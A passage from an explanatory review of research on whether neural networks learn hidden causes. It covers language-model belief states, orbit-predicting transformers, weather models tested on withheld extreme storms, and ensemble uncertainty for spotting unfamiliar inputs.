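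A linear readout from this network reproduced the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49. Its top guess was the active feature 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the writing model's exact probabilities. But a control network, trained on documents in which the feature jumped at random instead of moving to a neighbor on the ring, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing the features, and only about 0.08 came from learning the ring.

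A more specific test distinguished the two networks. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each feature and calculated which circular order of the features best fitted the averages. Jerpelea used only tokens before each document's first switch, because after a switch, traces of the previous feature could create a ring by themselves. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best in the network trained on the ring but ranked near the middle in the control.

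All these networks had been trained on the process that researchers later looked for in them. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on processes absent from their training. They gave six openly available models 20,000-letter sequences from 40 artificial processes, 30 of which they designed for the study. The models received no further training, so they could learn about each process only from the letters in the prompt.

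The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. Linear readouts then recovered the ideal beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. Some of this accuracy had little to do with the hidden states, since sequences in which each letter depended only on the previous one also gave high R² values in three of the four families of processes. The full processes still gave higher values in most cases, and for two families the activations contained more information about the beliefs than the next-letter forecasts could explain.

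Balcells and colleagues then tested whether the models used this information. At the last ten positions of a sequence, they replaced the belief encoded in the activations with one from a different history. The model's forecast shifted to what the new belief implied, but it did not shift this way when they inserted a random belief. This is better evidence that the models use the information than a readout alone, but every belief includes the next-letter forecast itself. Balcells and colleagues say it remains unresolved whether the rest of the belief affects predictions further ahead.

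They also chose processes that the models could predict well. Even so, one model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only as well as a forecaster who remembers just the last three to five letters. The processes were new to the models, but the models had presumably learned to infer hidden conditions from sequences, since ordinary text often requires it.

### Accurate orbits without a law of force

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network does when it must learn a new task from a few examples. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays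 where it is.

The hidden cause of these movements is gravity. Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the network would make use of this law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training on a new task. They gave it the true forces at 1% of the positions in our own solar system and asked for the rest. Its answers were poor. A simple method that copied the forces from the most similar known examples did well when it received the true masses, positions and velocities.

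Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, using 10,000 simulated systems. They applied symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of its answers. Each sample gave a different formula, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) or F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three of the five did not include distance. Symbolic regression on the comparison method's answers gave Newton's law every time.

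Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, and this search was limited to sums, products, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. Irregular errors would also produce strange formulas that change from sample to sample. The results do show that the network's answers did not follow Newton's law.

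### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on the hidden state. Vafa and colleagues designed a broader test, the **inductive bias probe**. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some rules over others when several fit the examples.

Their simplest case is a walker on a line with five positions. A network trains on sequences of moves (left, right or stay) that start at position 1, and never receives the position itself. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The probe then works as follows:

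1. Choose the hidden state to test for, here the walker's position.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and make 100 example sequences labelled by where they end.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and record the labels it gives to new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of examples, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare pairs of new sequences. If the network relies on position, two sequences that end in the same place should get the same label, and two that end in different places should often get different labels.

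The researchers also applied the probe to Othello, a board game in which players place and flip tiles. The hidden state is the whole board, and the networks were trained only on lists of moves. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than an uninformative model's. Unlike a transformer, the four other designs in the table carry a running memory from one step to the next.

| Network | Line: same state treated alike | Line: different states told apart | Othello: same state treated alike | Othello: different states told apart |
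|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Before fine-tuning, every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time on the line. In Othello, it was legal more than 99% of the time according to the paper's detailed results, though the main text says about 90%. A network could therefore predict legal moves almost perfectly and still not use the position or the board as the basis for a new task. The scores were higher on shorter lines.

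An orbit's state is a set of continuous quantities, so Vafa and colleagues replaced the random labels with simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar states.

The Othello networks were worse at telling two different boards apart when both allowed the same next moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on these pairs and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the right legal moves.

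### Objections to the two methods

Vafa and colleagues point out that when several different hidden states can be read from the same activations, a readout doesn't show which one the network uses. For example, Jerpelea's control network scored 0.41 without having trained on the ring. Replacing activations, as Balcells and colleagues did, partly answers this objection. Readouts can also produce false negatives. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly, although no linear readout can find the beliefs in it.

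A poor result after fine-tuning may reflect the new training rather than what the network had already learned. Vafa and colleagues checked this by varying the procedure. The transformer's Othello scores changed little between 10 and 500 fine-tuning steps. When the number of examples increased from 10 to 500, its score for distinguishing different boards rose from 0.36 to 0.85, but its score for treating identical boards alike fell from 0.86 to 0.58.

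Another of their results suggests the network had nevertheless learned a lot about the board. When they trained it to predict which color had more tiles, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without the earlier training. They also asked three large language models from 2025 to fill in force strengths from ten examples per solar system, without telling them that the numbers were forces, and most of the answers were poor. Textbooks and websites state Newton's law so often that a model's failure here is better evidence that it didn't apply the law than that it had never learned it.

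Another difficulty with the force test is that the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which the network could barely infer from the planet's path. A light planet follows practically the same path around a heavy star whatever its mass. The comparison method received the mass directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces in each orbit to the same maximum, which cancels out the planet's mass. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. The results were still poor, so the planet's mass cannot explain the whole failure.

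In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. The encoding divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate symbol, so at the start of training, neighboring intervals were no more related than distant ones. In the trained network, a linear readout recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters. Without accurate distances, a network can't compute a force that depends on distance.

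Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to correct small errors. The network's representation then depended on how many past positions it received.

| Positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, the network appeared to fit an ellipse and continue along it, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. Given two positions, it represented the force, but its long-range predictions were worse.

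This shows that encoding and context length matter, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Liu and colleagues used linear readouts, not the inductive bias probe. When time steps are short, subtraction gives a planet's acceleration from three successive positions. A readout might therefore find the force's components in any network that holds two positions and a good forecast of the third. Liu and colleagues' simplified data also gave every star the same mass. If the mass varied, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions would not be enough to calculate the force, and the network would need a longer history to infer the hidden mass.

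### Why the findings are compatible

Training on prediction rewards a network for keeping any information about the hidden state that improves its next or later predictions. In the three-state process, every difference between beliefs changes the forecast, so a network that loses track of the beliefs predicts worse. The force on a planet is different, because a network can predict the planet's next position from an accurate ellipse without representing the force. As with the two accounts of the trader's log, good predictions don't determine which account a network contains. Kori and Russo therefore argue that researchers should ask whether the data can identify each part of a world model separately.

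A readout tests whether information is present in the activations, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the network relies on it when learning something new. Shai and colleagues recount that earlier researchers recovered the board from the activations of transformers trained on Othello. Vafa and colleagues found that after brief fine-tuning, such networks tend to group boards by their legal moves. Both findings can be right, because a network could represent the whole board, which it needs for predicting later moves, and still generalize mainly from the features that matter most for the next one.

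### Causes that left a trace and causes that did not

These experiments indicate that a network can develop an internal quantity that tracks an unrecorded cause of its training data, provided that the cause leaves a pattern in the sequence and that tracking it improves prediction. The state of that cause is then a known unknown, which the network represents in the stronger sense. But none of the experiments tested whether a network could predict what would happen if someone forced the process into a chosen state.

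A model cannot learn about a cause that left no trace in its training data, such as a second switch that never moved. A light planet's mass leaves almost no trace. Storms stronger than any on record are a different problem because the physics that produces them may already have shaped the data.

Suppose the three-state process had a fourth state, never entered during training, in which all three letters are equally likely. If the process later entered that state, an observer who knew only the first three would still divide all her belief among those three. If she began by considering them equally likely, a single A would make her 85% sure of state 1, even though the process was in the fourth state. A large language model might do better by learning the new pattern from its prompt, but only after the fourth state had begun to affect the letters.

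## Withheld-data experiments: weather models and storms absent from their training

Weather forecasting lets researchers test how a neural network handles cases absent from its training in a real physical system. A learned weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state a few hours later. One such model, FourCastNet, predicts in six-hour steps and describes the atmosphere by 20 quantities, such as wind, temperature and pressure, on a global grid with points about 28 km apart. A five-day forecast takes 20 steps, with each step's output becoming the input to the next.

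FourCastNet learns only by reducing its errors on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and is not given the equations of fluid motion and heat that conventional models solve. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces ERA5 by running a physical model of the atmosphere and correcting it with observations.

A network that outputs pressure as a number can express a very low pressure even if its training data contains none. A storm stronger than any in that data is therefore an unseen case of an outcome the network can already express. Meteorologists call a storm that is physically possible but absent from the record a **gray swan**. Researchers can create one by deleting the strong storms from the record, training a network on the rest and then testing it on real strong storms. Since weak and strong storms obey the same physics, the remaining data might still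 contain enough information to predict strong storms.

### Removing the strong storms

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment. Forecasters grade tropical cyclones (hurricanes or typhoons) from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed. Stronger storms have lower pressure at the center, and normal sea-level pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). In ERA5, a typical Category 3 storm reaches 987 hPa, and Sun and colleagues counted a storm as Category 5 if it stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

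The experiment used five versions of the training data for 1979–2015. Removing the storms of Category 3 and above meant deleting every global snapshot with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which was a quarter of the data.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
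| Strong storms removed worldwide | Far too weak, rarely below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from the Western Pacific only | Below 970 hPa for many storms in that ocean |
| Strong storms removed from the North Atlantic only | Below 970 hPa for many storms in that ocean |

The second version is a control with as little data as the third, so its success shows that having less data did not cause the third version's failure. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each version from different random starting points, because results can vary slightly between runs. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

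In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on strong storms had its pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. All 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. They predicted a moderate Category 3 storm and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Comparing the five networks would not have revealed the error, because they all made the same mistake.

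The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before the storm passed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms predicted the first day's strengthening with some skill, but almost no strengthening after that. When it began a day after the storm passed 988 hPa, they predicted that the storm would weaken, back toward the pressures they had trained on. They predicted pressures as low as about 980 hPa, slightly below the 988 hPa minimum for the tropics in their training data, but that is less than half the drop needed to reach Category 5. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

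The usual measures of quality did not reveal the problem. The networks trained with and without strong storms had similar average errors for the whole globe and for the tropics, and they predicted weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well. A storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

Sun and colleagues tested only one network design, and they describe the relevance of their results to other models and other kinds of weather as speculation. They also left a wide gap in intensity between the training and test storms, since the strongest cyclones in the reduced data were roughly Category 2. A network trained on storms up to Category 4 might be able to forecast Category 5.

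### Learning from storms in another place

The networks trained without strong tropical storms still had many examples of pressures below 988 hPa, because large storms outside the tropics often reach them, but these examples did not help with the withheld storms. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from heat released by condensing water, and its fastest winds are close to the center. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their low pressure often comes with only moderate wind. The training data therefore lacked examples of such low pressure combined with the winds and other conditions of a tropical cyclone.

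Strong cyclones in another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms predicted strengthening for all 13 Category 5 storms tested there, and for 3 of them did about as well as networks trained on everything. A network could instead have learned separate rules for each ocean, since the inputs contain enough information to tell the oceans apart. The Western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the deleted snapshots and the North Atlantic for only 9%, so the networks in the North Atlantic test had kept most of their strong storms. Both groups did worse than networks trained on everything, possibly because they had fewer examples.

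Transfer between oceans does not require a network to have learned the law that governs the wind. Above the air slowed by the surface, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r the distance from the center, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward push that balances it. ERA5's storms satisfy this equation. Within about 200 km of the center, the networks' storms did not, whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. As with the planetary orbits in the previous section, a network could predict well without following the law. Missing balance also can't be the main reason for the failure on strong storms, because the successful networks lacked it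 too.

A second paper, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), names the two ways of predicting a local record. **Extrapolation** uses weaker events from the same place, while **translocation** uses equally strong events of the same kind from elsewhere. A regional gray swan is unprecedented in one place, but the training data includes equally strong events of the same kind from other places. A global gray swan is stronger than any similar event in the training data, so a model can predict its strength only by extrapolating.

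### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

Dubai's floods of April 2024 were a regional gray swan. In ERA5, a 100 km by 100 km area around the city averaged 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm for 1979–2020. Sun and colleagues estimated that such rain falls there about once in 154 years, but the 90% confidence interval runs from 38 to 140,000 years because a few decades of local data are too limited to estimate the frequency of such rare events precisely. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, both learned models, predicted a peak of more than 50 mm, while FuXi, another learned model, predicted only about 25 mm.

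The wind and humidity over Dubai were each within their local range, but together they carried more moisture north than in any earlier storm there. Elsewhere in the same band of latitudes, similar storms had brought up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours. To test whether GraphCast had learned from those storms, Sun and colleagues continued its training on altered data for 2008–2017. They reduced the rainfall of similar storms outside Dubai to at most 30 mm in 12 hours and left Dubai's data unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for the 2024 event then fell to just over 30 mm. It still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

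This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns about rain elsewhere to Dubai, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. Whereas the cyclone networks' data only lacked strong storms, the altered data lacked heavy rain and also trained the network to expect no more than 30 mm from such storms. A network that could extrapolate might have learned this false limit too. Deleting the storms and training a new network from scratch would be a better test, but Sun and colleagues considered it too expensive for models of this size.

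GraphCast also underestimated rainfall well within its training range. Sun and colleagues looked at the five heaviest rainfalls from comparable storms in 2020–2023, which peaked at around 90 to 100 mm. GraphCast's five-day forecasts gave 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included storms with up to 126 mm.

Part of the explanation is the way such networks learn. Suppose a storm will drop 90 mm on one of two neighboring towns and nothing on the other, with equal chances for each. A forecast that picks one town has an average squared error of 4,050 per town, because it picks the wrong town half the time. A forecast of 45 mm for both has an error of 2,025. Training that minimizes squared error therefore favors 45 mm, an amount that neither town will receive. This smoothing usually increases with the length of the forecast, as the storm's position becomes less certain. FuXi's forecast for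 Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, so its weak earlier forecast did not mean that the network couldn't exceed the local record.

### Scoring forecasts of records

Smoothing is central to a dispute about whether learned models can predict records. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with HRES, a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's physical model. It defined a record as a value outside the 1979–2017 range for one grid point and one calendar month. By that definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land, though one heatwave could produce many records at neighboring points.

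A record of this kind may still fall within the range of the training data as a whole. A January afternoon of 25°C may be a record for the month but cooler than an ordinary July afternoon there. Another region may have reached the same temperature every January under the same kind of weather. Many of these events are regional gray swans at most, and a model could predict them without extrapolating to strengths beyond its training data.

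Across all weather, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES did better at almost every forecast length for record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The learned models predicted too few records and made the ones they did predict too weak. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record, as if each network had a soft upper limit. Results for 2018 were similar.

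Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this comparison was unfair. GraphCast and similar models learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES calculates one possible course of the weather. Suppose the correct forecast for tomorrow's temperature is a bell curve centered on 30°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 34°C. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 30°C. In the rare case that the temperature breaks the record, this forecast is more than 4°C too low, and its error grows by one degree for every further degree of heat. Growing underestimates therefore don't by themselves show that a network has an upper limit.

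Choosing test days by what happened creates a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicted record heat every day would do very well on the record-hot days and badly on the rest. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on events that both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted to be records. HRES still did better, though this comparison covered far fewer events.

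Wessel and colleagues instead compared probabilistic forecasts. Each model produces an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes, and the share of them above the record is the forecast probability of a record. They tested two learned models, GenCast and FGN, against ECMWF's physical ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physical ensemble corrected for its past errors with a standard statistical method that many weather services use. They judged forecasts of whether a record would occur mainly by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the record occurs, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a 30% forecast for a record that does occur scores 0.49.

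| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member of the ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The learned models clearly did better than the uncorrected physical ensemble, but the correction closed much of the gap. The corrected ensemble completely missed about the same share of records as the learned models. However, it predicted too many records, and FGN's Brier score was still about 12% lower.

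The difference between an average and a single run does not fully explain why HRES did so well in the earlier study. In the bell-curve example, suppose the temperature reaches 35°C. The forecast of 30°C has a squared error of 25. A single value drawn at random from the same bell curve has an average squared error of 25 + 4 = 29, so a random run does worse than the average even on record days, and HRES must have had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the physical ensemble's average for more than 80% of the records, while a random run would be above it about half the time. HRES may have contained real information about the coming heat, or the ensemble may have been too cold.

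In Zhang and colleagues' study, HRES also balanced missed records and false alarms better than the learned models, which suggests that its forecasts did contain useful information. But Wessel and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that statistically corrected the learned models' single-value forecasts and found that they contained more information about extremes than the physical models' forecasts. Zhang and colleagues' study is still a good reason not to treat a single number from GraphCast as a warning of record heat, but it does not show that learned models' forecasts in general contain less information about records than those of physical models.

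The probabilistic result covers only heat in one year, so it does not settle the question for cold or wind. It also does not contradict the FourCastNet experiment. Both studies of records defined them by place and month, so the models could have learned from similar weather in other places and seasons. The networks trained without strong cyclones had no similar storms to learn from anywhere.

### Better paths, weak winds

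In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 tropical cyclones. They converted each ensemble's forecast storm positions into a probability map and scored it by how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. In 2025, FGN gave the actual position more probability than ECMWF's physical ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both models also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately.

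The models' peak winds were still too weak, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The training data are a likely cause. ERA5 underestimates the winds near a cyclone's center, and FGN and GenCast produced wind strengths close to ERA5's even after further training on a different set of ECMWF data. Unlike storms missing from the training data, these storms are in the record but at the wrong strength, so more years of the same kind of data would add more storms with the same error.

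Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, addressed the problem by training their model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones as well as global weather data. The database lists each storm's position, peak wind and size, and takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the weather data. For 2023–2024, the model's average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 km, against 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for the physical ensemble. It also predicted peak wind better than a specialized US hurricane model with a much finer grid.

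The inputs were still coarse global weather data, so they must already have contained clues to the peak wind. The earlier networks lacked accurate examples of the wind they were meant to predict, and people had to supply them. However, this did not test whether a network could predict storms stronger than any in its training data, because the database includes many of the strongest storms on record.

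Alet and colleagues can run up to 1,000 forecasts at once instead of the usual 50, which makes a rare outcome more likely to appear in at least one of them. If a model gives an outcome a 1% chance, all 50 forecasts will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99^50), while all 1,000 will almost never miss it. But running more forecasts does not help if the model gives the outcome almost no chance. Sun and colleagues made 5,100 forecasts across all 20 test storms with the networks trained without strong cyclones, and none realistically reached the observed minimum pressure.

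### Searching a model for storms nobody recorded

Researchers can also look for unrecorded storms by running a learned model for thousands of simulated years. Sun and colleagues warn that this may fail for the strongest cyclones, because a network that can't extrapolate will reproduce the limits of its training data. Simulated years from such a network would lengthen the record without reducing its missing mass.

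Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for such storms directly. They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves physical equations for the large-scale flow and uses a neural network to correct for what the equations leave out. The model is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any starting value would alter the forecast. This let Hakim and Agrawal choose an outcome and work back to the starting conditions that would produce it.

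Their target was a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned sharply west in 2012 and struck the US East Coast. They began with the real weather two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022 and repeated the following steps 1,000 times:

1. Run the forecast for 48 hours.
2. Compare the pressure near Sandy's landfall with a very low target. Add a penalty for large changes to the starting conditions and another for an abrupt change in the first hour.
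3. Calculate which small changes to the starting conditions would reduce the total, and make them.

In the final version, Fiona turned west and reached the mid-Atlantic coast with a central pressure of 919 hPa, below Sandy's 940 hPa. The same method worked for four other hurricanes that had stayed offshore, in forecasts of two to four days.

| Hurricane | Lowest pressure from the real starting conditions | Lowest pressure after the changes |
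|---|---|---|
| Fiona (2022) | 976 hPa | 919 hPa |
| Lee (2023) | 985 hPa | 929 hPa |
| Humberto (2019) | 984 hPa | 936 hPa |
| Maria (2017) | 989 hPa | 930 hPa |
| Gonzalo (2014) | 986 hPa | 922 hPa |

For Fiona, most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane. When Hakim and Agrawal kept only the changes within the hurricane, Fiona moved north much as before. When they kept only the changes to its surroundings, it turned west and reached 954 hPa. The important change shifted a trough, a southward dip in the high-altitude winds, so that it merged with the hurricane.

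The model therefore represented this storm in the stronger sense defined at the start of this report, as a particular storm with a cause that forecasters could look for. No one had put the storm into the model or listed it as a possibility. It followed from the model's rules, but Hakim and Agrawal found it only by searching. When they instead made 1,000 forecasts with random changes of about the same size, none came close to the result.

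None of the 1,000 random trials produced the storm, which suggests that the chance of producing it this way is below about 0.3%. This is not the storm's actual probability, because real uncertainty about the weather does not follow the same random pattern. Hakim and Agrawal say their method does not show how likely the storms are. As a partial check, they compared the trough with weather-balloon measurements over Virginia and found it about as cold as the most extreme readings for that time of year.

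It is also uncertain how far the result applies to models that learn everything from data, since people supplied most of NeuralGCM's physics. A search for extreme results can find ones caused by a model's errors as easily as realistic ones. For example, in the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms, a search for very low pressure might lead to the same unstable states that produced its few readings of 970 hPa.

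NeuralGCM's grid was too coarse to show the center of a hurricane, and from the real starting conditions it simulated Fiona with a pressure of 976 to 990 hPa, compared with a true value of about 930 to 935. Starting from the altered conditions, two versions of NeuralGCM with finer grids also produced a Sandy-like storm, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal have not yet tested the altered conditions in a high-resolution conventional model, which could show whether the storm still appears when its center is simulated in detail.

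## Measurements of uncertainty: do models signal unfamiliar inputs?

The weather networks trained without strong cyclones all forecast Hurricane Lee to be much weaker than it was, so comparing their forecasts gave no warning. A system that can't predict an unfamiliar event would still be useful if it signaled that the event was unfamiliar, because a person could then take over. This ability is easiest to test in image classifiers, since a researcher only has to show the network a picture of something not on its list of labels.

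### Disagreement between networks

The networks in an ensemble usually train on the same data from different random starting points, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities. Engineers measure the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty by subtracting the average entropy of the networks' individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. This is the formula from the coin examples, with networks in place of hypotheses. Suppose two networks label photos as cats or dogs.

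| Probability of "cat" from network A | From network B | Total uncertainty | Due to chance | Epistemic (disagreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

When the two networks are each fairly sure but contradict each other, the formula counts about half the uncertainty as epistemic. When both give 50%, it attributes all the uncertainty to chance, which is reasonable for a blurred photo. But if both networks have learned that pointed shapes mean ears, they could give 90% for "cat" on a photo of an airplane, and the formula would give the same result as for a clear photo of a cat that both rated at 90%.

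More training data should reduce disagreement among an ensemble's networks. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proves that, under certain statistical assumptions, epistemic uncertainty eventually falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested whether disagreement falls with more data, using ten networks and CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. Disagreement rose until the training set reached about a thousand photos, then fell. It was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones when the training set was large, but about the same for both with the smallest training sets.

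Epistemic uncertainty starts low because barely trained networks make similar predictions. If ten of them each give every label a probability of 10%, the total uncertainty is 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten labels, but the formula attributes all of it to chance because the networks agree. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to this lack of variety. They prove that new independent examples never increase an exact Bayesian model's epistemic uncertainty on average, and conclude that the problem comes from how ensembles approximate such a model.

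The proof assumes that once the correct hypothesis is known, one observation gives no information about another. Young gives an example where this assumption fails. Suppose two coins land out of sight and you must predict the second. Seeing the first would not help, so the whole bit of uncertainty is due to chance. Then a sensor reveals only whether the coins match. You still can't predict the second coin, but anyone who saw the first now could, so the whole bit has become epistemic. New data can therefore raise epistemic uncertainty for good reason. This does not explain the CIFAR-10 result, though, because the photos fit the independence assumption well.

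Young also proves that an ensemble's disagreement can depend more on how engineers train it than on what the data leave undetermined. If several networks train on many simulated versions of the hidden-bit problem described earlier until each gives the best possible forecast, 50%, their disagreement is zero, although the uncertainty about the bit is entirely epistemic. In another case, many settings of a network's weights fit the data perfectly, and training leaves any part of the weights that the data don't determine at its random starting value. Doubling the scale of the starting values then quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions, even though the data are unchanged.

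### Why larger networks agree more

A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, so Fellaji and colleagues expected more disagreement within ensembles of larger networks, but they usually found less. On CIFAR-10, Fellaji and Pennerath found the least disagreement in ensembles of large networks trained on little data, where they had expected the most. These ensembles rated photos of house numbers, which were not in their training data, as more familiar than new photos from CIFAR-10's ten categories. Ensembles of small networks trained on a lot of data did the same.

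*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that a large network already contains something like an ensemble. For example, if individual networks' probabilities for "cat" vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the averages of groups of 16 networks have a standard deviation of only 5 points, because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the group's size. If the layers of a wide network average over many internal parts in a similar way, whole networks will agree even when their parts disagree.

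Kirsch demonstrated the effect for explicit groups by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 networks into groups and comparing the groups' averages. As the groups got larger, their averages disagreed less on photos of house numbers, and the ensemble became slightly worse at recognizing those photos as unfamiliar. Kirsch then searched a single wide network, trained on handwritten digits, for ten sub-networks that each classified digits well but used selections of its weights that were as different as possible. These sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks, which Kirsch says is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. The total uncertainty of the ten sub-networks together was a poorer guide to unfamiliar pictures than that of the original network.

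To fix this, Fellaji and colleagues bias each network slightly toward a different label. For every 20 real training examples, the network biased toward "cat" also receives the equivalent of one fake example labeled "cat". The real data outweigh this bias where they are plentiful, but elsewhere the networks disagree. The table shows how often disagreement changed in the expected direction when the researchers used the next larger training set or network. MNIST contains handwritten digits and SVHN contains house numbers.

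| Images | More data lowered disagreement: ordinary ensemble | With biased networks | A larger network raised disagreement: ordinary ensemble | With biased networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| SVHN | 88% | 97% | 17% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42% | 98% | 15% | 100% |

The remedy helped much less with detecting unfamiliar pictures. The usual score for detection, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. The biased ensemble raised the average score across all sizes of network and training set from 69% to 74% for CIFAR-10 and from 77% to 78% for SVHN, but lowered it from 88% to 86% for MNIST. The bias makes the networks disagree where they have little data, without giving them any information about what else they might encounter.

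Disagreement can also fall without harming detection, because AUROC depends only on how the pictures rank. In Kirsch's digit networks, greater width reduced disagreement but slightly improved the detection of clothing pictures. Low disagreement is more serious when it stays low as errors grow. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports this in networks that make predictions about connected objects, such as sensors on a road network. The ensemble members made very similar predictions, and when the inputs shifted and errors grew, using an ensemble improved the probability forecasts by less than 3%.

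### When a detector can learn to recognize the unfamiliar

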